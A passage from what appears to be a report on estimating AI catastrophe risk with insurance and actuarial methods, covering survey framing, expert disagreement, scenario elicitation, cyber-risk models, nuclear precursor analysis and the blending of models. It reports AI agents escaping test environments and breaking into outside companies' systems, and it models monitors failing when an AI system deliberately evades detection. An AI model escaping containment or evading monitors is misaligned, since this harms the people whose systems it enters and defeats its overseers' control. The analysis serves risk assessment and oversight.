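A much larger effect appeared when the tournament's organizers surveyed 912 college graduates. They first asked for probabilities as percentages. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same group ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails in a coin toss and a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. They then asked for the chance of each disaster in the form "1 in X". These were the medians:

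| Disaster by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If these were chances of losing $1 million, the expected loss from the AI risk would be $20,000 by one method and about 3 cents by the other.

The organizers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had more effect. People who think extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1 percent because it feels like the bottom of the scale. "1 in 100" looks large next to the chance of dying from lightning. But the very rare examples could also have pulled answers down too far. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some people rare examples as percentages and others common examples as odds.

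Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though quantitative training could reduce it. Even if researchers were a thousand times less sensitive than the graduates, the change in method could lower a 5 percent estimate 600-fold, to about 1 in 12,000.

Their own survey shows that wording affects researchers' answers to other questions. They asked some respondents for the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by certain years, and others for the year in which that chance would reach certain levels. A 50 percent chance was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second.

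The order of the questions may also matter. With answers from both formats combined, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that considering these examples could have moved the date, but the definitions and instructions also differed between the two questions.

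### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a public event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers in the original survey. The audience chose to attend, so they were probably already more worried than most people. The organizers also changed the wording slightly and replaced open answers with ranges.

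Surveys of the general public also differ from each other. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities (2024) found that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 percent, compared with 2 percent among the college graduates in the tournament's survey. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1 percent, which shows that a median can hide a large group with much lower estimates.

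Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. AI Impacts described the subject vaguely in its invitations and offered $50, to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found none that would change the results much.

Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. Thinking about the problem may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Grace and colleagues also report that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10 percent chance. But they give the same group's median for that outcome as 5 percent. The two figures can't both be right, because if 71 percent of the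 group answered above 10 percent, the median must be above 10 percent too.

The Delphi panel was more open to self-selection, because experts could nominate themselves through a public form. Saeri et al. invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. People who specialize in a danger may be especially worried about it, and RMS had a similar problem with its four hurricane scientists. About a fifth of the Delphi panel also left before the last round.

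### A range or a disagreement?

An insurer would want to know whether these estimates show imprecise ambiguity (experts share a range) or conflict ambiguity (experts disagree). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. But that is an average over all of the panel's questions, many of which concern quantities for which a forecaster can give a range.

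Most projects recorded one probability of AI catastrophe per person, so the results show how much people disagree but not how unsure each person is. A researcher who wrote 5 percent might have been just as willing to write 1 or 15 percent. The Delphi experts spread their points over five levels of harm, which showed how unsure they were about its size, but not whether an expert who put 20 points on catastrophe would have been just as willing to put 5.

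These surveys can therefore measure only conflict ambiguity, and there is a lot of it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed on the typical severity of a risk but disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. Field found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. A figure halfway between the camps may represent almost nobody's opinion. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median, so using the mean instead of the median could by itself triple an insurer's expected loss.

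### Did discussion narrow the gap?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated for four months but moved little closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute then arranged a smaller collaboration between people with strongly opposed views, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The concerned group were specialists, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group estimated a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics estimated 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much toward the other.

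The strict definition of an existential catastrophe required humanity to go extinct, or to collapse to fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output for at least a million years. When the organizers asked instead about more than 60 percent of humans dying within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1 percent and the concerned group's to 32 percent. The ratio between the two medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap in percentage points grew. An insurer would care more about that gap, because expected losses depend on it.

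Both groups also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about 1 point. The groups could agree about almost everything that happens in the next few years and still disagree about what will happen by 2100.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments explains some of the disagreement among AI experts in general. Field found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Unfamiliarity explains less of the disagreement among people who had spent months debating those ideas.

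The tournament's organizers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can check a forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because someone could also have good reasons to expect the danger to come late.

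### How accurate have the forecasters been?

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these concerned AI progress, and forecasters had given too little probability to what happened in every case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives these figures for the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome:

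| AI test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters expected too much progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued existing trends.

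These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no disaster scores well until a disaster happens.

The errors about AI progress give some reason to think that the older catastrophe estimates were too low. In LEAP's figures for 2100, the risk is 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If we ignore the cases in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance should estimate the risk at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Raising that chance to 50 percent more than doubles the estimate, to 6 percent. However, the 2 and 10 percent figures are opinions, and correct forecasts of test scores don't show that they are right.

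The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the tournament's more accurate participants held different views about long-term dangers. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results to date give little reason to trust worried participants more than unworried ones, or vice versa.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. Suppose the risk of AI-caused extinction is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The chance of getting through the first four years is then about 99.84 percent if the specialists' 3 percent is right, and about 99.98 percent if the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is right. These chances are so close that surviving those years barely helps us choose between the estimates, and it helps even less if most of the danger lies later in the century.

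Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner, but that will still take years. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 31 percent that AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2035. If no such event happens by then, a skeptic who had said 5 percent will have been more accurate, but the experts had also implied a chance of about 69 percent that none would happen.

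## How would an underwriter's methods change the elicitation of AI risk?

Most surveys of AI catastrophe ask each person for one probability of one very broad disaster. An underwriter would break that question up, because an insurer can't price a risk until it knows what would trigger a claim. The practices described so far suggest this procedure:

1. Define the event, the period and the smallest loss that counts, precisely enough for a stranger to decide later whether it happened.
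2. Split the event into scenarios, each with its own route from cause to loss.
3. For each scenario, ask how often someone or something sets it in motion, and how likely each later step is if the earlier ones succeed.
4. Ask separately how large the loss would be if the scenario ran to the end.
5. Take a range and a written reason for every answer.
6. Combine the answers into an exceedance curve.
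7. List what the calculation leaves out.

### The wording of the event

AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. No claims adjuster could decide whether that second outcome had happened, so two researchers who both answered 5 percent may have meant different things. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is much closer to contract language, but forecasters also need a rule for deciding when AI caused the damage. For example, criminals might use a chatbot to write the email that lets them shut down a hospital. Two forecasters who expect the same attacks could give different probabilities if only one of them would attribute the deaths to AI.

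A contract may also need an aggregation clause, which states when several losses count as one event. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies name the factor that links the losses, such as a shared flaw in one model. If the threshold for a catastrophe is $100 billion, the clause would count ten linked attacks that cost $15 billion each as one $150 billion catastrophe, rather than as ten incidents below the threshold.

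### A hypothetical attack on infrastructure

The following example is invented, and its numbers only show the arithmetic. The question is how likely it is, in one country and one year, that attackers who use a general-purpose AI model will interrupt the supply of electricity or water and cause at least $100 billion of damage. A panel of experts gives these answers:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
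|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that the attackers get into the operator's network | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| If they do, chance that they reach the equipment that controls the supply | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| If they do, chance that they interrupt the supply for days | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| If they do, chance that the damage reaches $100 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The central figures give 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. The panel also thinks that 90 percent of successful attacks would cost about $200 million, 9 percent about $5 billion and 1 percent about $100 billion. The average cost of a successful attack is then $1.63 billion.

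Insurers often treat yearly losses as the sum of a random number of events, each with a random cost:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of events and each Z is the cost of one. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the same formula for AI disasters. If the costs don't depend on the number of events, the expected loss is the average number times the average cost, which is 0.04 × $1.63 billion = $65 million a year here.

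The exceedance curve shows how much the answer depends on the probability in the last row of the panel's table. When that probability changes, the probability of the smallest losses changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| | 0.1% of successes cost $100 billion | 1% do | 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing at least $200 million | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| At least $5 billion | 0.36% | 0.4% | 0.56% |
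| At least $100 billion | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss per year | $29 million | $65 million | $225 million |

Moving the number of attempts from its low to its high value, with the other inputs at their central values, multiplies the expected loss by five. The same change to any one of the three steps in the attack multiplies it by three or four. For the chance of the worst outcome, the change multiplies the expected loss by almost eight and the probability of a $100 billion loss by 50. A panel that spent most of its time on how attackers get into networks would therefore learn little about the probability of a catastrophe. It would learn more by discussing what could turn an outage of a few days into a national disaster, such as a shortage of replacement equipment.

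If all five inputs are at their low values, the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is 1 in 500,000. If all are at their high values, it is about 1 in 42, which is 12,000 times as large. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so if each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth and the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for the result spans a factor of only about 120. But the same expert may be too pessimistic about every input, and then the errors add up.

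The panel also has to estimate how many attacks would succeed without AI. Suppose there would be four attempts a year, with chances of success of 15, 15 and 10 percent for the three steps. That gives 0.009 successful attacks a year, so AI adds 0.031, or about three quarters of the total. Nobody could identify which attacks made up that three quarters. Forecasts of "attacks in which AI was used" and "additional attacks due to AI" are different, so the question must specify which one is needed.

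### Ranges with reasons

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect such ranges. Their team at the nonprofit SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and answer a second time.

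Asking people for a range of probabilities would show imprecise ambiguity, the uncertainty within each person's own estimate, which most surveys of AI catastrophe couldn't measure. Asking for their reasons would show whether two people disagree about the world or have only read the question differently.

The SaferAI team accounts for consistently pessimistic experts by drawing all the inputs for each simulated result from one expert. This keeps a pessimistic expert's high estimates together, so the final curve includes the futures that expert described. Mixing one expert's estimate of the number of attacks with another's estimate of their chance of success would make the extremes look less likely than the experts believe they are.

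### Problems with multiplying steps

Suppose half the invented attackers are skilled groups and half are unskilled. The skilled groups have a 35, 35 and 18 percent chance of passing the three steps, and the unskilled ones have a 5, 5 and 2 percent chance. These average to the panel's 20, 20 and 10 percent, which multiply to 0.4 percent. But the true chance that an average attempt succeeds is 1.1 percent, almost three times as high, because most groups that pass the first step are skilled.

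An expert who answers the question as asked would allow for this. Among groups already inside the network, the chance of reaching the control equipment is about 31 percent, not 20. Experts can easily miss this, so an elicitor should remind them at every step to consider only the attackers who have succeeded so far.

Small errors in the probability of each step also compound when a scenario has many steps. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole scenario has about a 35 percent chance. An expert who puts each step at 80 percent gets about 11 percent. Adding steps can therefore make a disaster look less likely than it is if the expert slightly underestimates each one.

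Murray and colleagues discuss a related trade-off. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to connect to AI tests, but they force the modeler to choose particular routes. An expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on every method they know, including ones nobody would list. The SaferAI team stops splitting a step when choosing routes would add more error than it removes. An elicitor could also ask for the overall probability before showing the experts the steps, then have them explain any large gap between that figure and the product of the step probabilities.

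Routes that the model omits are harder to deal with. Analysts sometimes add a "leak" term, a probability for all the causes they have not modeled. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they accept that they have not found every route. In the invented example, the central estimate for the chance of a $100 billion loss is 1 in 2,500 a year. If the omitted routes have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the true total is about 1 in 700, and most of the risk lies outside the model. Any figure for the omitted routes would be a guess, but so is leaving the term out, which assumes that their chance is zero.

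### From test scores to cyber losses

The largest published attempt at this method is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Two of the nine involve sabotaging infrastructure. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and reports from security companies, and had a specialist review each model.

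The team then connected the factors to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked how likely criminals with full access to an AI system would be to succeed at a given step if a particular task was the hardest the system could solve.

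This took the experts a lot of time, because the model of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five levels of difficulty. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, and they covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented security professionals.

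In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with AI as capable as it was in October 2025 than without AI. It rose the most for phishing by amateurs. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could.

The expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which were wide and lopsided, with a few very high values. This lowered the averages, and several small decreases multiplied into a large one. At least part of the apparent drop in damage therefore comes from how the language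 model set its ranges.

In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave probabilities that differed by 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70 percent lower. In some cases, the humans' answers implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' answers did. The risk estimate depends heavily on who answers, even with the same model, benchmarks and questions.

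Human experts made mistakes too. One estimated that a factor would be only a third as high with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. Experts far from the group's average should usually be less certain, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their ranges varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

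To test whether reviewers notice bad numbers, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, and the false numbers may have been easy to spot.

The study's estimates are least informative about catastrophes, because its ranges describe uncertainty about the average damage and can miss rare attacks that do far more. Murray and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which an exceedance curve shows. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and improvements in defense; the second omission would make the totals too high. For now, the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

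### Biology and other approaches

Estimates of biological risk have even less data to start from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can consult decades of records on software flaws and break-ins, while no comparable database exists for biological attacks. It proposes using SaferAI's method anyway, with a panel that includes specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and defense. They would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would multiply these estimates together.

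The panel would have to imagine most of the attacks it was judging. A long period without a given kind of attack sets a loose upper limit on its annual rate. Thirty years without one would rule out only rates above about 10 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes two other attempts. Luca Righetti used historical studies, expert judgment and forecasting to turn the results of AI tests into probabilities and damage estimates for bioterrorism. Elija Perrier proposed borrowing "lookalike" loss distributions from fields with better data. This gives the modeler a plausible shape for the largest losses, but the choice of field largely determines how heavy the tail is.

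Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues ask for the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in a band that can span a factor of ten or more, rather than giving an exact figure. These bands suit the quality of the evidence, but an insurer could hardly use them to set a price.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on which method is best. They note that the European Union's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define it. They also explain that nuclear methods transfer poorly because an engineer can list most of the ways a cooling system fails, while a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and its plausible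 answers can mask errors. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so the doubts they raise about the field also apply to their own method.

### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have another source of evidence on rare accidents. In precursor analysis, they study events that removed some of a plant's protection and calculate how likely the remaining protection was to fail. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply and the emergency generators start normally. If the generators and all the other backups had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the event counts as 0.0001 of an accident. The estimated accident rate is then

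sum of these probabilities ÷ years of reactor operation.

The US nuclear regulator set up its accident precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The program's main purpose was to estimate the risk from all the country's reactors together, because a single plant has too few events to support an estimate.

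The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how the screening works. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 in a first check and studied the other 24. Nine of those passed the threshold, and an inspection identified a tenth event that did. For faulty equipment, the threshold is an added 1 in a million chance of damage to the reactor core.

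A few events account for most of the estimated risk. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, two account for about 65 percent of the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had an estimated accident probability above 1 in a million, and three were above 1 in 10. If each event is counted at the highest threshold it passed, the total is about 0.36 accidents, of which those three contribute 0.3. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how well analysts judged those three events.

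In 2026, AI agents at several organizations escaped their test environments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents had broken into the systems of four outside companies. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI safety lab and OpenAI disclosed three other cases on one day in August.

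These incidents look like precursors, since a safeguard failed and no catastrophe followed. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from them also requires estimating how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Suppose there were ten such escapes in a year, and experts put the chance that each would lead to $100 billion of damage between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 100. If half the escapes went unreported, the estimate would only double. Almost all of the uncertainty is in the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. Nuclear analysts can use failure records of pumps and generators to estimate the equivalent chance for a reactor, but AI analysts have very little comparable data.

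The circumstances of a test also matter. If an agent escaped its test environment after researchers had told it to attack computers and switched off its usual restrictions, the escape would be better evidence about the test's containment than about the products that customers use. An escape without any such instruction would be more worrying.

The incidents are more useful for estimating the probability of smaller events. If developers published the number of test runs and the number of escapes, analysts could calculate how often containment fails. A panel could then use that rate for one step of a longer scenario. The rate would need updating whenever a developer improved its containment.

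All of these methods depend on consistent reporting. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that other security-critical industries count near misses as incidents, and proposes the same for AI. Under its proposal, what counts as an incident depends on the claims a developer makes in a written national security case for its system. The paper concedes that this would give developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous, voluntary database for others, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

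Researchers have begun to analyze the causes of individual AI incidents, and one project used language models to suggest causes from written reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls such analysis "nascent". Most of it concerns causes and general patterns, so researchers have done little to estimate how often incidents will happen.

### Asking insurers to cost AI disasters

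Carpenter and colleagues propose that the US government write scenarios of AI disasters and require insurers to estimate the losses, as the Treasury does each year for terrorism. Trout and colleagues recommend something similar, and suggest that the Federal Insurance Office could commission the scenarios within the terrorism program. War games about AI already exist, including some in which players respond to a loss of control over an AI system, but they don't produce systematic estimates of the damage.

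The exercise would be cheap, since the terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The program also reaches far more insurers than a voluntary project could. More than 700 companies probably took part in the Treasury's 2017 exercise, compared with 57 underwriting firms in Lloyd's 2023 exercise.

In the invented infrastructure attack, insurers might discover that the worst outcome would cost $200 billion instead of $100 billion, which would raise the expected loss from $65 million to $105 million a year. That correction is useful, but raising the chance of the worst outcome from 1 to 5 percent would change the expected loss more, and an exercise like the Treasury's doesn't address that chance.

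*Dark Speculation* goes further by proposing that underwriters estimate probabilities as well as losses. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One team would keep writing new scenarios to move disasters out of the last group, and a separate team of underwriters would assess each scenario. Separating the teams is sensible because people who have spent months on a scenario may come to believe it.

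But the paper also recommends richly detailed stories, and detail can mislead an underwriter who did not help write them. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely but often easier to picture. This may also explain the high answers to AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI. Underwriters should therefore estimate the probability of a whole class of events, such as any attack that disables a major cloud provider for a week, and use the detailed story only to work out the cost.

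Insurers' answers would also have gaps. In 2024 the Treasury asked insurers about property damage, lost business income and claims for injured workers from a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. An engineered epidemic would kill many people who have no connection to such policies. And if insurers widely attach the new generative AI exclusions, they could truthfully report small insured losses from a disaster that cost the country far more. The government could fix this by asking for insured losses twice, once under the policies as written and once as if they had no AI exclusions.

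Carpenter and colleagues answer the complaint that AI disasters are too unpredictable by noting that many would end in familiar kinds of damage. A week without electricity costs roughly the same whether a storm or an AI system caused it. This is a good argument when the disaster resembles past ones, and the exercise is easy enough to try in those cases. It doesn't help with a disaster that leaves no functioning insurers, or one that spreads through many countries and industries at once.

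### Systems that change and adapt

The SaferAI study describes AI as it was in October 2025. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete has doubled every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it has grown about elevenfold since then. Linking risk to test scores is meant to keep estimates current, because anyone can look up the estimate for a new system's score without another round of interviews. This works only until systems can solve every task in the benchmark. A panel then has to start again with harder tests, which can take experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario. Language models could do this much faster, but the tenfold disagreement over ransomware is a reason to check their estimates against people's first.

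Underwriters cope with change partly by selling cover for only a year at a time. Forecasts of AI risk could also have an expiry date, and the panel could name developments that would end them early, such as a new model that solves the hardest task in the set. This suits questions about next year's cyberattacks much better than questions about extinction by 2100.

A harder problem is that AI systems, unlike hurricanes, may respond to the safeguards. Insurers have some experience with adversaries, since terrorists choose poorly defended targets, but the safeguards around an AI system may have to hold against the system itself.

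Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions in tests. If they fail independently, both miss the same action 1 time in 10,000. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the system is trying to avoid detection, in which case each monitor would miss half of its dangerous actions. The chance that both miss an action rises 26-fold, to about 1 in 385, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of evasion. More tests of the monitors on cooperative systems would not reveal the problem. The panel should estimate the chance of deliberate evasion separately, with its own range, because a single failure rate for the monitors would hide it.

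## How should conflicting estimates be combined?

A panel that works through these steps still has a separate exceedance curve for each expert. Someone then has to pick one curve or merge them, and the method of merging can change the estimate several-fold. Insurers have the same problem when they license two or three catastrophe models that disagree.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging losses

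Insurers mostly merge models in one of two ways. Frequency blending averages the models' probabilities for a given size of loss. Severity blending averages their losses at a given probability. The two methods usually give different answers.

Suppose Model A puts the 1-in-200-year hurricane loss at $30 billion and Model B puts it at $60 billion. In both models, the yearly probability halves with every extra $10 billion:

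| Yearly losses above | Model A | Model B | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.5% | 4% | 2.25% |
| $40 billion | 0.25% | 2% | 1.13% |
| $50 billion | 0.13% | 1% | 0.56% |
| $60 billion | 0.06% | 0.5% | 0.28% |

Severity blending averages the two models' 1-in-200-year losses, which gives $45 billion. Frequency blending averages the models' probabilities of exceeding a given loss. That average is 0.5 percent for a loss of about $52 billion. For a loss of $45 billion, it is 0.8 percent, or once in 126 years.

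The gap exists because a probability can't fall below zero. At $60 billion, Model A's probability is almost zero, but the average is still more than half of Model B's. Frequency blending therefore gives some probability to very large losses that are plausible under only one model.

With other curves, frequency blending can give the lower estimate. Suppose the two models' 1-in-200-year losses stay the same, but their probabilities of a loss above $40 billion are 0.3 and 0.7 percent. The average is 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200, so frequency blending gives $40 billion, less than the $45 billion from severity blending. This happens when the pessimistic model's probability falls more slowly than the optimistic model's between their two 1-in-200-year losses.

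Calder, Couper and Lo (2013), in slides titled *Catastrophe Model Blending*, explain frequency blending as ordinary probability theory. If the insurer doesn't know which model is right, then

P(loss) = P(loss if A is right) × P(A is right) + P(loss if B is right) × P(B is right).

They see severity blending as a way to avoid being badly wrong. If one model's estimate is 100 and the other's is 200, the blended estimate of 150 is unlikely to be exactly right or very far off. They prefer frequency blending for adding up an insurer's total exposure because it keeps each simulated storm intact, so a storm that damages both the homes and the offices an insurer covers still damages both after blending. Severity blending averages the losses from unrelated storms, so the insurer can't trace what one storm would cost it or what its reinsurer would pay. Both methods give the same expected loss, which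 is the average of the models' expected losses.

Rating agencies and regulators also influence how insurers combine models. Mao reports that the rating agency AM Best starts from a straight average when a company supplies results from several models. S&P, another agency, prefers companies to use at least two models because a company that uses only one can choose the one whose results suit it best. Florida's insurance regulator did not permit blending at all when the Casualty Actuarial Society held a seminar on the subject (CAS 2013).

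### Why blending lowered the Florida premium

Dietz and Niehörster compared both methods with the α rule, which Walker and Dietz had proposed for setting an insurer's capital. They gave the 15 hurricane models equal weight. Both blends produced a premium below the $11.3 billion that the rule gives at α = 0.5. They found that an insurer would have to multiply the frequency-blended premium by at least 1.15 to reach that figure, which implies that the premium was about $9.8 billion before multiplying. The severity-blended premium needed a multiplier of 1.08. The frequency-blended premium was also lower than the premium from 12 of the 15 models taken alone.

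Much of the shortfall comes from a single outlier, the most pessimistic model. At α = 0.5, the insurer averages only the highest and lowest capital requirements, so this model gets half the weight, compared with one fifteenth in an equal blend. Without it, severity blending gave $10.11 billion, above the benchmark of $10.07 billion, but frequency blending still gave only $9.3 billion. Dietz and Niehörster attribute this to the shape of the loss curves, which climbed more steeply in the pessimistic models as storms became rarer.

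That shape doesn't hold for all models. Interpolating between Mao's figures for two other models gives a 1-in-200-year loss about 1 percent higher under frequency blending than severity blending. Dietz and Niehörster also had to work from the finished curves because they didn't have the underlying catalogues of storms.

For the homes in Dominica, the multipliers were 1.3 and 1.09. Equal weighting gave one sixth of the weight to the model in which homes have no protection. That model's weight had to rise to 28 percent for severity blending to match the benchmark, and to 69 percent for frequency blending.

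An insurer that considers all 15 Florida models equally likely should still use the frequency blend to calculate its chance of ruin. But the weights in a blend describe only what the insurer believes, and α separately measures its dislike of ambiguity. An insurer that wants a cautious price may therefore not get one by weighting the models equally.

### Four formulas for single probabilities

Forecasters usually combine single probabilities instead of whole curves. The arithmetic mean and the median need no explanation. A third formula uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To find the geometric mean of the odds from n experts, multiply their odds together and take the nth root. A fourth, called extremizing, then pushes the result away from 50 percent by raising the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1:

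pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(γ/n).

With γ = 1 this is the plain geometric mean. The formulas give very different results for small probabilities:

| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.003% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 2.1% | 0.32% |

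The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest estimate and barely changes if the lowest falls to one in a million. The geometric mean is sensitive to both, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. The median stays the same if the lowest estimate falls or the highest rises.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each formula gives the correct probability. Averaging is right when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If both are equally likely to be meant, and the probability of a yes is 30 percent for one and 80 percent for the other, the overall probability of a yes is 55 percent.

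The same reasoning applies to three experts if exactly one of them is right. Cover that pays $1 million then has an expected loss of about $37,000. An insurer that used the geometric mean of odds would price it at $10,300 and lose money on average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that only the arithmetic mean keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5 percent, so the probabilities add up to about 97 percent instead of 100.

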